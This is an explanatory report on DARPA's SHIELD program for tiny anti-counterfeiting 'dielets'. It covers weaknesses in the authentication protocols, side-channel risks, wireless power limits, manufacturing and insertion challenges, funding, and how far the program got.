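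With the repair, the dielet performs one encryption per check instead of two and exchanges 258 bits with the phone instead of 448, even though the serial number grows from 64 bits to 128. But the repair and the new enrollment procedure together take up an extra 4 percent of the dielet's allowed area in a 32-nanometer process.

A thief can still sort moved dielets by running ordinary checks, but this protection forces the thief to run them through the server, where 900 tamper failures from one user ought to attract attention. This works only if users have to identify themselves and somebody reads the log.

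The formula's use of XOR creates another weakness. Anyone who can alter the answer on its way to the server can flip a sensor bit without knowing the key or changing the zeros that the server looks for. Someone who knew which bit had tripped could set it back to normal. The trustworthy phone that Lee and colleagues require would prevent this when buyers use their own readers, but not when a seller runs the check for them.

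The counter also creates a new way to disable genuine parts. The dielet advances its counter whenever it answers, but the server advances its own copy only when a check succeeds. If someone makes a dielet answer eight times without sending the answers to the server, the dielet's counter moves out of the range the server will try, and the part fails every later check. A competitor could do this on purpose, or it could happen by accident if a worker had a bad network connection and the phone discarded the unsent answers.

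Jin and van Dijk guarded against an attacker who used a strong antenna to run down many dielets at once. Before a dielet will answer, the phone has to send back the first 30 bits of that dielet's serial number. This does little to protect a single dielet, because it transmits its serial number to anyone who asks. According to Jin and van Dijk's slides, DARPA had accepted that an attacker might disable dielets one at a time. Lee and colleagues were unwilling to accept this, so their version makes the server prove that it knows the key before the dielet advances its counter.

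| Protocol | Hides sensor status from a thief | Protects a single dielet from being disabled | Encryptions by the dielet | Bits exchanged with the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's example | No | Yes | 2 | 448 |
| Jin and van Dijk | Yes | No | 1 | 258 |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 2 or 3 | 358 |

The bit counts for the two later protocols come from the formulas in the paper by Lee and colleagues, but the paper's comparison table lists both as 100 bits lower. Their protocol also brings back the second trip to the server, so a check would again take about as long as in DARPA's version.

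### Did the finished dielets use the repair?

Jin and van Dijk addressed their findings to the teams that DARPA had funded, and an early version of their paper was public in 2015, well before either team had a finished dielet. The posters, slides and press reports about the two dielets do not give the exact messages, so it is unclear whether the teams acted on the findings.

SRI's documents mention neither a counter nor tamper sensors. If SRI's dielet had no sensors, a thief would not need try-and-check, because any dielet that still worked after the move would pass. The binding would then depend entirely on how hard it is to remove a dielet intact.

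More is known about Northrop Grumman's dielet. It had a 320-bit one-time programmable memory for the identification number and the key, according to EDACafe's *Extremely Low 10 W Read Power*, an announcement about the memory's supplier, Kilopass. A 64-bit number and a 256-bit key would fill all 320 bits, leaving no room for a counter. However, Suko and colleagues say that part of the key came from a PUF, so some of the memory may have been free. Such memory can hold a simple counter if the dielet permanently sets one more bit at each check, although setting a bit takes more power than reading one.

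A better clue is that Northrop Grumman's dielet has a random number generator, which DARPA's protocol did not call for. If the dielet mixed its own fresh random number into each encryption, its answers would never repeat, and it could defeat try-and-check without a counter.

### Stealing a blank or copying a key

A dielet that has never been inside a chip is more useful to a thief than one that has, because the thief doesn't have to remove it from a package and risk tripping its sensor. Jin and van Dijk's enrollment procedure makes a dielet stolen in transit useless until it has completed its initial check. But anyone with a reader can carry out the radio part of that check, so the server must accept initial checks only from the assembly plant. An insider at the plant could still enroll a genuine dielet with a bad chip, and every later check would pass.

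The remaining option is to build a fake dielet, which requires a real dielet's key. With the right tools, a laboratory can strip away layers of a chip and touch fine needles to the wires that carry the key. Many secure chips have a protective mesh over their circuits, but Wang, Shi and colleagues warn in *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Anti-probing Solutions* that attackers have already bypassed some of these meshes. Lee and colleagues concede that their protocol is still vulnerable to this kind of probing.

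Probing is slow and expensive, and each success yields the identity of only one chip. The counterfeiter could put the same key into a thousand fakes, but they would all have the same serial number. A counter makes this harder still, because if one copy passes 20 checks, the server's counter moves 20 steps ahead and the other copies fail unless someone updates them too. Stealing the server's whole list of keys would be far more profitable than probing chips.

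Power analysis is cheaper than probing and doesn't damage the chip. The power a chip uses depends slightly on the data it is processing. An attacker records the power during many encryptions, guesses one byte of the key, and tests whether the guess predicts the recordings. Each byte has 256 possible values and the key has 32 bytes, so the attacker needs to test only about 8,000 guesses instead of 10^77 possible keys. A dielet is an attractive target because it takes all its power from the reader, so an attacker who builds the reader controls the power supply.

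DARPA's example protocol doesn't limit the number of challenges, so an attacker could record 100,000 encryptions in about two hours at the roughly 0.07 seconds per exchange estimated earlier for Northrop Grumman's data rate. Jin and van Dijk's dielet stops responding when its 8-bit counter reaches its maximum, which is at most 255. A maximum of 255 would still allow 17 checks at each of the 15 handovers in DARPA's Joint Strike Fighter example.

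This limit protects the key more than the counter mode does. Jaffe showed in *A First-Order DPA Attack Against AES in Counter Mode* that power analysis can work on this form of encryption even when the attacker knows neither the starting counter nor the output. Attacking SHIELD would be easier because the reader chooses the challenge.

Experts disagree about whether the limit is enough. In *A Strong Mutual Authentication Protocol for SHIELD*, Ozcanhan and Turksonmez (2020) concluded that the scheme "has not matured yet" and that the improved protocols were still vulnerable to known side-channel attacks, including power analysis. Their alternative sends more data, uses more memory and performs more encryptions, but a dielet has little capacity for any of these. In 2024, Lee and colleagues argued that a low limit leaves the attacker with too few recordings, given the noise in the measurements.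 Researchers have extracted AES keys from unprotected microcontrollers with fewer than 255 recordings, but a dielet powered by radio should give a much noisier signal. Settling the question requires measurements on a real dielet.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Within months of DARPA's announcement, *Can the SHIELD protect our integrated circuits?* (Koushanfar and Karri, 2014) called for open evaluation and a thorough security analysis of the scheme. Try-and-check is a good argument for this. Two academics found the flaw because DARPA had published its example protocol, and they found it while the teams could still change their designs. Northrop Grumman planned to slip counterfeits into real supply chains in the program's last phase. That would test how well the system works in practice, but it might not reveal a flaw of this kind.

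Early review matters because nobody can update a dielet. The cipher and the protocol are part of the circuit, and the dielet may stay inside its host for decades. AES with a 256-bit key is a conservative choice for that long. The protocol and the circuit are more likely to fail than the cipher.

The factory is another possible source of permanent flaws. SRI had its dielets made in a 28-nanometer process at TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. A malicious foundry could add a few transistors that leaked the key by radio. Lee and colleagues exclude design, fabrication and assembly from the threats their protocol addresses. This risk is easier to manage than most others in the supply chain, because a laboratory could check a few dielets from each batch with the methods DARPA's TRUST program developed for larger chips.

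If someone found a serious flaw after millions of dielets had gone into packages, the server's operator could require users to identify themselves, limit how often they may check a part, or watch more closely for suspicious patterns. None of this would help against an attack like try-and-check, which takes place entirely between the thief's reader and the dielet. The operator would then have to stop trusting the affected dielets, and buyers of those chips would have to go back to inspecting them by hand.

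## Why was a 0.1 mm chip hard to make, test and insert?

A secure protocol is useful only if factories can make millions of dielets, write a key into each one and put them into packages without breaking them. The dielets' small size kept the silicon cheap, but it left little room for an antenna, and ordinary chip-making equipment could barely handle them.

### Collecting power with a tiny coil

A changing magnetic field produces a voltage in a coil of V = 2πf × B × N × A, where f is the frequency, B the strength of the field, N the number of turns and A the area inside each turn. A contactless bank card has room for turns of about 4,000 square millimeters, while a dielet has room for only 0.01, or 400,000 times less. Northrop Grumman's dielet works at about 400 times the card's frequency, but in the same field each turn still produces only about a thousandth of the card's voltage, so the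 reader has to create a much stronger field at the dielet.

The simplest way to get more power to the dielet is to move the reader closer. At distances much larger than the reader's coil, the field weakens with the cube of the distance. Power depends on the square of the field, so doubling the distance cuts the power 64-fold. A wider reader coil reaches farther, but most of its field misses the dielet. According to the University of Illinois' *RF Wireless Power Transfer to Chip-Scale Apparatuses*, the power a coil receives falls to practically nothing beyond about five coil diameters. For a coil as wide as the 0.1 mm dielet, that distance is half a millimeter, but DARPA wanted to place the dielet one millimeter deep.

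Arakawa (2017) simulated the problem in *Near-Field Wireless Power Transfer to and Communication with Chip-Scale Devices*, a thesis from the same university. When a reader coil 1 millimeter wide sent power to a 0.1-millimeter coil 1 millimeter away, only 0.001 percent of the power arrived, so a reader would have to transmit 5 watts to supply 50 microwatts. Much of the loss came from a poor electrical match. The two coils affected each other so weakly that most of the power reflected back into the reader's circuit.

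Gong's group developed a three-coil link for SHIELD that reduces this loss by adding a loop of wide metal, 1.5 millimeters across, in the same plane as the reader's coil. The reader's coil drives the loop, which drives the dielet. Arakawa measured an efficiency of about 0.13 percent at 1 millimeter, more than 100 times that of a two-coil link. Some of the improvement came from raising the frequency from 2 to 5.7 gigahertz, which would account for a factor of about eight because power in a link this weak rises roughly with the square of the frequency.

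The dielet then has to convert the radio signal into direct current, and it loses most of the received power in doing so. In Arakawa's simulations, a mismatch between the coil and the rectifier (the converting circuit) wasted half the power, and the rectifier converted only about 11 percent of the rest. If a dielet had the same losses, a reader 1 millimeter away would have to transmit about 0.7 watts to supply the dielet's circuits with 50 microwatts. If the worker held the probe 0.6 millimeters off center, the reader would need almost 3 watts, which is a lot for a handheld device.

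The coil and the circuits also need the same space. Foundries require a minimum amount of metal across the whole chip, and metal inside or under a coil carries stray currents that waste energy. In Arakawa's simulations, this metal could halve the coil's quality factor, a measure of how well it stores energy. For the version designed for an ordinary chip process, Arakawa therefore doubled the coil's width to 0.2 millimeters, which gave it four times the area of a dielet. The wider coil also made room for the communication circuits.

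The radio in *A 5.8GHz power-harvesting 116μmx116μm "dielet" near-field radio* (Zhao, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) came closer to DARPA's target, but it still took up about 35 percent more area than a dielet, even without the cipher a dielet needs. The journal version, *A Batteryless Padless Crystalless 116 μm 116 μm Dielet Near-Field Radio* (2020), notes that such a small chip has no room to store energy. It therefore has no reserve if the worker's hand slips and the field weakens during a check.

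*CMOS THz-ID* (Khan, 2020) gives a range of about 1 millimeter for the 116-micrometer radio. The table compares this radio with three larger tags that Arakawa reviewed.

| Tag's antenna | Reported distance | Distance divided by antenna's longest side |
|---|---|---|
| 56 by 2 mm, outside the chip | 300 mm | 5 |
| 1 by 0.5 mm, on the chip | 5 mm | 5 |
| 0.2 by 0.2 mm, on the chip | 1.1 mm | 6 |
| 0.116 by 0.116 mm, on the chip | about 1 mm | 9 |

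The designs differ in frequency and reader power, so the ratios are only a rough guide. They suggest that a 0.1-millimeter dielet would work at a distance of 0.5 to 1 millimeter, which leaves little margin at the depth DARPA intended.

### Getting a reply back

The dielet's reply returns over the same weak link. If 0.13 percent of the power gets through in each direction, less than two millionths of the power the reader transmits can come back as a signal. The reader also has to keep transmitting while it receives the reply, because the dielet would otherwise lose power.

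In *An Inductive-Coupling Blocker Rejection Technique for Miniature RFID Tag*, Zhao, Kuo and Niknejad (2016) added coils and transmission lines to the reader's circuit board to suppress the reader's own signal, which interfered with the tag's reply. This made the reply about 25,000 times stronger relative to the interference. Their test tag, 0.2 millimeters wide, could then send 625,000 bits per second. But it harvested only 12 microwatts, a quarter of a dielet's power budget, even though it had four times a dielet's area.

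SRI's dielet has two antennas on the chip. A patent application by McBride, Kane and colleagues at SRI describes a chip that uses one frequency for power and another for data, so the reader can filter out the strong power signal while it receives the weak reply. But both antennas have to fit on a square 0.1 millimeters wide.

### Why 1 millimeter was too short

If the dielet lies 1 millimeter below the surface, a 1-millimeter link works only when the probe touches the package directly above it. A protective coating on a finished circuit board, or a taller part next to the chip that keeps the probe from lying flat, could put the dielet out of reach. Northrop Grumman later aimed for a range of more than 3 millimeters.

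Tripling the range by making the reader more powerful would be impractical. If the reader's coil grows in proportion to the distance and keeps the same quality factor, the share of the power that reaches the dielet falls with the cube of the distance. Tripling the distance would therefore take 27 times the power, raising the 0.7 watts estimated above to about 19 watts. A longer range instead requires a more efficient rectifier, a dielet that uses less power, a larger coil or extra coils to relay the field. Gong and colleagues chose relay coils for their planned 10-centimeter extender, which would let the reader be up to 5 centimeters out of line before the power fell to a quarter.

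Another option is to put the reader inside the package. *On-chip RF interrogation for heterogeneous RFIDS* (Collins, 2021), a patent assigned to the defense company BAE Systems, describes a dielet attached to the host die, with a circuit on that die to read it. The signal then travels almost no distance. But the host's designer has to add that circuit, and the host needs power during the check, so a clerk could no longer test a loose part from a tray.

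### Writing millions of different keys

Northrop Grumman had its dielets made at GlobalFoundries, a contract chip maker, on 300-millimeter wafers, according to *IFTLE 363 IMAPS 2017 Part 4*, a report on a packaging conference (Garrou, 2017). Each wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, but the number of dielets it yields depends heavily on the width of the gaps between them, called streets, which are destroyed in cutting. Streets 20 micrometers wide use up very little of a wafer when the dies are 10 millimeters wide, but almost a third of it when they are 0.1 millimeters wide.

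In 2016, RFID Journal reported Northrop Grumman's count of 3.5 million dielets per wafer. A year later, Garrou reported about 4 million, with 20-micrometer streets. The table compares these figures with simple calculations that ignore losses at the wafer's edge.

| Basis of the count | Dielets per wafer | Contacts at 400 dielets each |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated: 120 micrometers from center to center | 4.9 million | 12,300 |
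| Garrou | about 4 million | 10,000 |
| RFID Journal | 3.5 million | 8,750 |
| Calculated: 150 micrometers from center to center | 3.1 million | 7,900 |

Every dielet needs its own key and serial number, but a factory prints the same pattern across the whole wafer. The key and serial number therefore have to be written afterward, through needles at wafer test. Each needle needs a metal pad to touch, typically about 50 micrometers wide, and four such pads would cover an entire 0.1 mm dielet.

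Time is an even bigger problem than space. A machine that spent one second on each dielet would need 36 days to finish a wafer of 3.1 million. Northrop Grumman's test controller programmed 400 serial numbers each time the needles made contact, so a wafer would need only about 7,900 contacts. That would take a little over two hours at one second per contact but 22 hours at ten seconds, so the method is practical only if programming is quick.

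Finding faulty circuits is a smaller part of the work. An established process might leave 0.1 defects per square centimeter, or about 70 per wafer. Even if each defect ruined a dielet, millions of good dielets would remain.

But a wafer test can't detect damage from later steps. After cutting, the only way to test a dielet is by radio, and a machine testing one dielet at a time would need more than a month per wafer. It makes more sense to wait until the dielet is in its host, since the plant has to read it then anyway to link the two records. The risk is that by then a dead dielet will be inside a good chip. If thinning, cutting, pick-up, placement and sealing each left 99 percent of dielets working, about 5 percent of the host chips would contain a dead one. The maker would have to add a second dielet or sell those chips without a working tag, in which case a buyer might take them for fakes.

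Neither SRI's poster nor the abstracts of Northrop Grumman's talks give a yield for any of these steps, so it is hard to judge how close either process was to mass production.

### Thinning and cutting the wafer

A new 300-millimeter wafer is about 775 micrometers thick. Dielets cut from it at that thickness would be almost eight times as tall as they were wide, so factories grind silicon off the back of the wafer before they separate the dies.

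DARPA suggested a final thickness of about 10 micrometers. Northrop Grumman's dielet was 20 micrometers thick (Ralston and Chorosinski, 2016, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) using Small "Dielets"*), and SRI's was 30. The bending load that a thin silicon plate can bear before it snaps rises with the square of its thickness. All else being equal, Northrop Grumman's dielet could therefore bear about four times the load of a 10-micrometer one, and SRI's about nine times. The extra strength helps a dielet survive assembly, but also makes it easier for a thief to remove in one piece.

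Sawing is slow because there are so many dielets. They repeat every 120 micrometers, so a saw would need about 2,500 cuts in each direction, almost 1.2 kilometers in total. At 50 millimeters per second, that would take six and a half hours. Dies 10 millimeters wide need about 14 meters of cuts. Saw blades also usually need streets wider than 20 micrometers, because they chip the silicon on either side.

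Plasma etching avoids both problems by using a reactive gas to remove the silicon in all the streets at once. Lasers can also make narrow cuts. Georgia Tech's Packaging Research Center was responsible for dicing and handling on Northrop Grumman's team, according to RFID Journal, which does not mention the method the center chose. Researchers are still studying how to cut very small dies. Yadav, Li and colleagues (2026) propose using extremely short laser pulses to make tiny dies that contain a single transistor of gallium nitride, a material used in radio and power electronics, in *Sub-Millimeter GaN-on-Si Dielet Fabrication in Advanced Packaging Substrates Using Femtosecond Laser*.

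### Picking up a speck of silicon

Factories normally cut a wafer into dies while it is stuck to a sheet of tape, then stretch the tape to spread the dies apart so that a machine can pick one up without hitting its neighbors. A needle pushes the die up from below, and a nozzle lifts it off by suction.

An ordinary needle or nozzle could easily be wider than a dielet, and a push from below could crack silicon only 20 micrometers thick. Releasing the dielet is also difficult, because one that thin weighs about half a microgram, and static electricity and traces of moisture can hold it to the nozzle far more strongly than gravity pulls it down. An air current can also carry it away.

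Before they had working chips, the teams made blank dielets to learn how to cut, sort, pick up and place them. DARPA published pictures of these blanks in 2015. In 2017, Garrou still described pick-and-place as "challenging", but reported that Northrop Grumman had developed a way to insert the dielets into host packages.

As a partial solution, the company and Georgia Tech developed a way to enclose each dielet in a larger piece of material that standard tools can grip, before it has to be picked up. The process spreads the dielets out on a surrogate wafer, which serves only as a support, and encapsulates them there. The extra material costs little compared with silicon and protects the dielet from the nozzle.

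The encapsulating material could also protect the dielet from a thief's tools, as a block of plastic cut out of the package would. It would have to hold the dielet firmly during assembly but tear it apart during removal, which makes it harder to design than a material that only has to hold the dielet.

Georgia Tech has continued to work with chips of this size. Victor (2025), a researcher there, described encapsulating dense arrays of test chips that had no working circuits. The chips were 150 micrometers wide and 10 to 30 micrometers thick, with gaps of 10 to 50 micrometers between them. The aim was to connect many small chips so closely that they behave almost like a single piece of silicon. Part of the work was to find the smallest gap that the encapsulating material could fill at each chip thickness.

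Moving many dielets at once would also help. At an assumed 10,000 placements per hour, one machine would take 400 hours to place the 4 million dielets from one wafer. Budd's 2019 patent, *Chip handling and electronic component integration*, describes cutting a thinned wafer while it is attached to a rigid support, then releasing only selected dies onto a target. If the host packages were 10 millimeters apart and the dielets 133 micrometers apart, a machine using this method could release about every 75th dielet in each direction and fill a whole panel of packages in one step. The next panel would get the neighboring dielets. This works best when the packages are still joined in a regular grid, so it would not help with finished chips in a broker's tray.

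### Getting the dielet into a package

Inserting the dielet is easier than ordinary chip assembly in one respect, because it has no wires to connect, so nobody has to line up its contacts. It works even when rotated or upside down, because a magnetic field passes through the coil in either direction. It must still lie flat, close enough to the surface and where the worker expects to find it.

SRI chose a package with plenty of room. The Kyocera package that Kane and colleagues show has 228 leads and holds a Xilinx FPGA. Manufacturers shape the layers of ceramic packages like this one before firing them, so they can form the dielet's well without drilling into a finished part. The well also fixes the dielet's position, which makes the probe easier to aim.

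An FPGA in a large ceramic package is a favorable case because it is expensive enough for its maker to justify a special housing. Most of the counterfeits in DARPA's figures were cheap parts, which usually come in molded plastic. To make a plastic package, a machine forces hot, liquid compound around the die. The compound contains hard filler particles that can be tens of micrometers across, a substantial fraction of a dielet's width, and the flow could carry a loose dielet out of position. The assembly plant would have to glue the dielet down first or insert it after molding. Gluing it to the outside of a finished chip, as SRI also proposed, avoids the flow but gives a thief easier access.

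*Apparatus and method to attach a wireless communication device* (Bintang, 2016), a patent assigned to the chip maker STMicroelectronics, describes a radio tag placed between two dies inside a package, with no electrical connection to either die. A thief would have difficulty reaching the tag there, but a dielet in the same position might also be hard to read, because the metal layers in a die weaken the magnetic field. The design also requires a package with at least two dies.

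### Protecting the host chip

A chip maker is unlikely to accept a one-cent tag that makes a $100 part fail in service. DARPA listed several ways a dielet might harm its host, including strain in the package, broken hermetic seals and radio interference. It also wanted the dielet to last as long as the host, for 100,000 hours of operation, or more than 11 years of continuous operation.

Packaging materials expand more than silicon when heated, which causes strain. A typical plastic compound expands by about 10 parts per million per degree Celsius, and silicon by less than 3. Over a change of 200 degrees, the mismatch is about 0.15 micrometers across a dielet, compared with about 15 micrometers across a host die 10 millimeters wide, so the dielet adds little to the movement the package already has to withstand. Local damage is the greater danger, because a sharp corner of silicon can start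 a crack, and moisture that collects beside a poorly bonded dielet can turn to steam during soldering and split the plastic.

Hermetic packages, which are common in military and space equipment, have an airtight seal that keeps moisture out, usually under a metal lid. A dielet under the lid is well protected, but the metal blocks the reader's signal. The glue that holds a dielet inside the sealed space must also not give off moisture or other vapors, because they would be trapped there. Putting the dielet in a well on the outside of the package lets the signal reach it and leaves the seal intact, as long as the well does not cut through the wall, but the dielet is then exposed.

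The reader and the host can interfere with each other. The reader produces a strong field within a millimeter or so of the host, and the field can induce voltages in the host's wiring. This matters most on a finished board that is switched on, where a stray voltage could cause an error. A loose part has no power during a check, so there is no operation to disturb. A sheet of metal just below the dielet, such as a ground layer in the package, can also cancel much of the reader's field. A dielet that works well in one package may therefore fail in another, so each new type of package would need its own tests.

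The lifetime target has little to do with how often people use the dielet. Even 255 checks of two seconds each would add up to less than nine minutes of operation. But the dielet gets hot whenever its host does, and heat can slowly change stored charge, transistors and the bond between the dielet and the package. Engineers can't wait 11 years for a result, so they test chips at a higher temperature and estimate how much faster the parts age:

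Acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]

E is the energy needed to trigger a particular kind of failure, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C. A test of about 1,300 hours, or nearly eight weeks, at the higher temperature would then simulate 100,000 hours of use at 55°C.

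The formula applies only to failures that heat speeds up in this way. It does not predict whether the package will crack after repeated heating and cooling, so the maker also has to cycle sample parts between hot and cold. These tests would have to be run on the host and dielet together, because a dielet that survives on its own could still damage the package around it.

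## How far did the program get?

Bernstein described SHIELD as a "technology demonstration" in DARPA's announcement (2014). DARPA never intended the program to end in a finished product, and Bernstein expected industry to adapt later versions for large-scale use. The program still had to show that a dielet could protect a real supply chain, and DARPA set aside most of the last phase for that.

The plan had three phases over 48 months. According to DARPA's program summary, contractors would develop the dielet's technologies in the first phase and design and manufacture the dielet in the second. The third was to be a year-long trial in a real defense supply chain. A government red team, acting as the attacker, would try to get fakes past the system. DARPA would measure how many fakes the system caught and how often it wrongly flagged genuine parts.

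In January 2015, DARPA awarded $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI and $4.1 million to Draper (Defense One, *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program*). SRI had until July 2016 to finish its first phase (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *SRI International joins Northrop and Draper to safeguard military from counterfeit electronics*, 2015). In July 2016, DARPA added $7.3 million for Northrop Grumman's second phase, due by January 2018 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Northrop Grumman zeroes-in on technologies to protect military from counterfeit electronics*, 2016). These dates allow 18 months for each of the first two phases. A year-long trial after that would have ended in January 2019.

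### What DARPA spent

DARPA funded SHIELD from its applied research budget, under the heading Information & Communications Technology. Three DARPA budget books show how the funding changed: one issued in February 2015, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), and a third from 2018. The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2016 began in October 2015.

| Fiscal year | Earlier figure ($ million) | Latest figure ($ million) | Main work done or planned |
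|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 5.0 | Set limits on size, power and timing; choose the cipher |
| 2015 | – | 17.25 (estimate) | Model the dielet; design dummies for package tests |
| 2016 | 27.0 | 21.0 | Measure test circuits; choose technologies for the second phase |
| 2017 | 18.0 | 16.0 | Manufacture prototype dielets and start testing them |
| 2018 | 6.0 | 5.0 (estimate) | Put dielets in packages; test reliability; demonstrate the system |
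| 2019 | – | 0 | None, because the program was ending |

The latest figures add up to about $64 million, more than the $50 million that Scientific American reported. The contract awards above total $30.5 million. The rest presumably paid for SRI's second phase, the final phase, smaller research contracts and the government's own testing.

The budget books also show some delay. In February 2015, DARPA planned to build prototype hardware in fiscal 2016, along with the network appliance that would let users check parts remotely. The 2017 book lists the appliance and the prototype dielets as plans for fiscal 2017. The test circuits the teams measured in 2016 may count as prototype hardware, but the appliance was about a year late.

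That left a lot of work for the final and smallest budget of the main contract period, about $5 million. DARPA planned to continue testing the dielets, put them into packages, check them with a reader at several points in a supply chain, and use stress tests to show that they did not harm their hosts. It also loosened the requirements for the demonstration, which could now take place in an "actual or environmental facsimile" of a supply chain. That wording allowed a simulated supply chain, which the original plan did not.

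### What happened to Draper's work?

Draper seems to have developed parts for a dielet but not a complete one. Military & Aerospace Electronics wrote in 2016 that all three contractors had developed dielets, but the poster by Freifeld and Chaparala covers only Draper's fragility trenches and its heat and X-ray sensor, not a cipher or radio. AFCEA's later article on the program credits the industry work to Northrop Grumman and SRI and leaves Draper out.

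DARPA may have wanted the other teams to use Draper's technology. In fiscal 2016, the agency picked the "best-fit" technologies from the first phase to use in the second-phase dielets. It based the choice on hardware measurements and on how well the designs worked together. The 2017 budget book does not name the technologies DARPA chose.

The book mentions a separate chip for evaluating the first phase's power and sensor technologies, which DARPA planned to make in a 65-nanometer process. The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area. A 65-nanometer process fits roughly 3 million transistors into a square millimeter, or about 30,000 into the area of a dielet. This is less than a third of what the full design needed, so the chip could test individual circuits but could not fit the full design at dielet size.

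A sensor that worked on this chip would not necessarily work on a finished dielet. Draper's sensor has to hold an electric charge for years behind a thin layer of insulation, and newer processes generally have thinner insulation, which leaks more. Northrop Grumman was also getting a temperature sensor from Sandia, and SRI's documents do not mention sensors. It is therefore unclear whether any of Draper's work reached a finished dielet.

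### What the teams built

The dielets that DARPA (2015) pictured in September 2015 were still dummies. Northrop Grumman and its software supplier, RFID Global Solution, had a SHIELD exhibit at a DARPA Demo Day while Bernstein ran the program.

Both teams went on to make real dielets. Northrop Grumman used a 14-nanometer process, according to a talk abstract by its engineer Len Chorosinski on the website of CALCE, an electronics reliability center at the University of Maryland. SRI used an older 28-nanometer process. A 28-nanometer process fits roughly 15 million transistors into a square millimeter, so the planned 100,000 would take up about two-thirds of a dielet, compared with about one-third in a 14-nanometer process. Northrop Grumman therefore had more room for its PUF and random number generator, although parts such as coils do not shrink as transistors do.

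SRI published the clearest evidence of a working system in a poster by Kane and colleagues. The poster has an electron microscope image of the dielet and a picture of it on Lincoln's nose on a penny. It also shows a Xilinx FPGA in a Kyocera package with a dielet inside. For a successful check, it shows the signal in the reader and a "PASS!" on an Android screen. SRI's partners included Kyocera and two security companies, Tozny and Tyfone.

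The poster does not specify whether the dielet that passed was inside the Xilinx part at the time, and a dielet that works on a laboratory bench may not work in a package. The poster's picture of a dielet going into its well is computer-generated, but the finished part suggests that SRI carried out this step at least once.

A recorded pass proves that the dielet, reader, phone and server can complete a check together, but it gives almost no information about reliability. After one successful attempt, the true success rate could still be as low as 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. SRI surely ran more than one check, but neither its poster nor its slides give the number of attempts or failures.

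### What does level 6 mean?

In the AFCEA article, Leef said the teams had demonstrated SHIELD's proof of concept and reached technology readiness level (TRL) 6. The article is undated but almost certainly from mid-2019. Bernstein was still the program manager in the July 2018 slides by Bernstein and colleagues, and Leef had taken over by January 2019. According to the article, Leef joined DARPA "last year", companies had submitted proposals for a new program in May, and that program would begin in the fall.

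The TRL scale runs from 1 to 9, and the levels near the middle differ mainly in where a test takes place:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 4 | Parts work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Parts work together in a realistic setting |
| 6 | A prototype of the system works in a realistic setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in the setting where people will use it |

A good simulation of a parts warehouse could be enough for level 6, while a successful trial in a working defense supply chain would support a claim to level 7. Leef's claim is therefore consistent with SHIELD having carried out the demonstration described in DARPA's later budget books, but it is not evidence that the original trial took place.

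The level also came from a program manager who was looking for partners, and the article does not describe the tests behind it. "Proof of concept" usually refers to level 3, so the wording was loose. A TRL doesn't measure whether a factory can make something in volume, so a dielet could work well as a prototype and still be impractical to insert into a million packages. The Pentagon has a separate scale for that, the manufacturing readiness level, and Leef gave no such level for SHIELD.

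### Did the supply-chain trial take place?

A full trial before the AFCEA interview seems unlikely, given the schedule. As Johnson (2019) reported in *Securing the supply chain with dielets and diamond dust*, Leef said DARPA had spent three years on research and design and was now testing two prototype dielets. The article appeared in the January/February issue of Federal Computer Week, as the original 48 months were running out. By mid-2019, SHIELD was in its "final stages".

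A year-long trial could have begun in 2018, alongside the prototype tests, or after the interview. DARPA had requested no new money for fiscal 2019, though agencies can often spend research funds after the year for which Congress provides them. DARPA's program summary lists the supply-chain demonstration as a goal of the final phase and describes the program as complete, but does not report what happened in that phase.

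None of the DARPA and contractor documents cited here reports a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a red-team result. The budget books give only plans for fiscal 2018, and the posters and slides describe the technology. DARPA may have withheld some results because a detailed account of successful attacks would help counterfeiters. A buyer deciding whether to rely on dielets would need at least the overall rates.

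False alarms would matter a great deal because most parts are genuine. Suppose 1 percent of parts are fake, and the system catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the genuine parts. In a shipment of 100,000, it would catch 950 fakes and reject 990 genuine parts, so more than half the alarms would be false. If 5 percent of the dielets were dead, as in the earlier estimate of assembly losses, the system would reject about 4,950 genuine parts, or about five for every fake it caught. Workers who saw that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them.

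DARPA would have had to check about 3,000 genuine parts with no failures to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail. At two seconds each, the checks would have taken less than two hours. It would have been harder to make 3,000 host chips with dielets inside and send them through ordinary storage, shipping and soldering.

A red team would need fewer parts. If it moved 59 dielets by the same method and the system caught all 59, DARPA could be 95 percent confident that the system would catch at least 95 percent of such attempts. But a thief who used acid instead of a blade, or a lower soldering temperature, might succeed much more often, so the red team would have to repeat the test for each method.

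This trial would have measured how likely the sensors are to register a removal, which is the most important number missing from the security analysis. It would also have measured how often legitimate handling trips them. Draper's oven and X-ray tests show that a sensor responds to heat and radiation, but they don't establish either rate for a dielet in a package.

The same documents also do not report the outcome of the stress tests, which were meant to show that dielets had "no adverse impact" on the host's performance or reliability.

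### Linking the dielet to a shared ledger

In July 2018, before the prototype tests were over, Bernstein and colleagues proposed a larger system around the dielet. Their slides include a design from IBM Research that would record each part's history on a blockchain, a ledger that several organizations keep copies of. Each block of entries contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous block, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch that the other organizations can detect.

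The dielet would connect a physical part to its entries in the ledger. At each handover, a worker would scan the part, and software on the scanner would add the result to the ledger. Designers would add design certificates, factories their manufacturing logs, distributors their transfer records, and equipment makers their installation details. Later entries could cover use, disposal and suspected counterfeits. "Smart contracts", programs that run automatically when a certain entry appears, could notify the next owner or update the part's status.

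This would help with one weakness of a central server, because a part's history would survive if a single company closed or altered its records. A recycler would also find it harder to invent an old repair to explain heat damage, since everyone would see that the entry was new. But a blockchain protects entries only after someone has made them, so if a dishonest assembly plant registered a used chip as new, the ledger would preserve the false entry.

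The secret keys would also have to stay off the ledger, since anyone with a copy could forge dielets. A protected server would have to check each answer and report the result to the ledger, so users would still depend on whoever ran the server.

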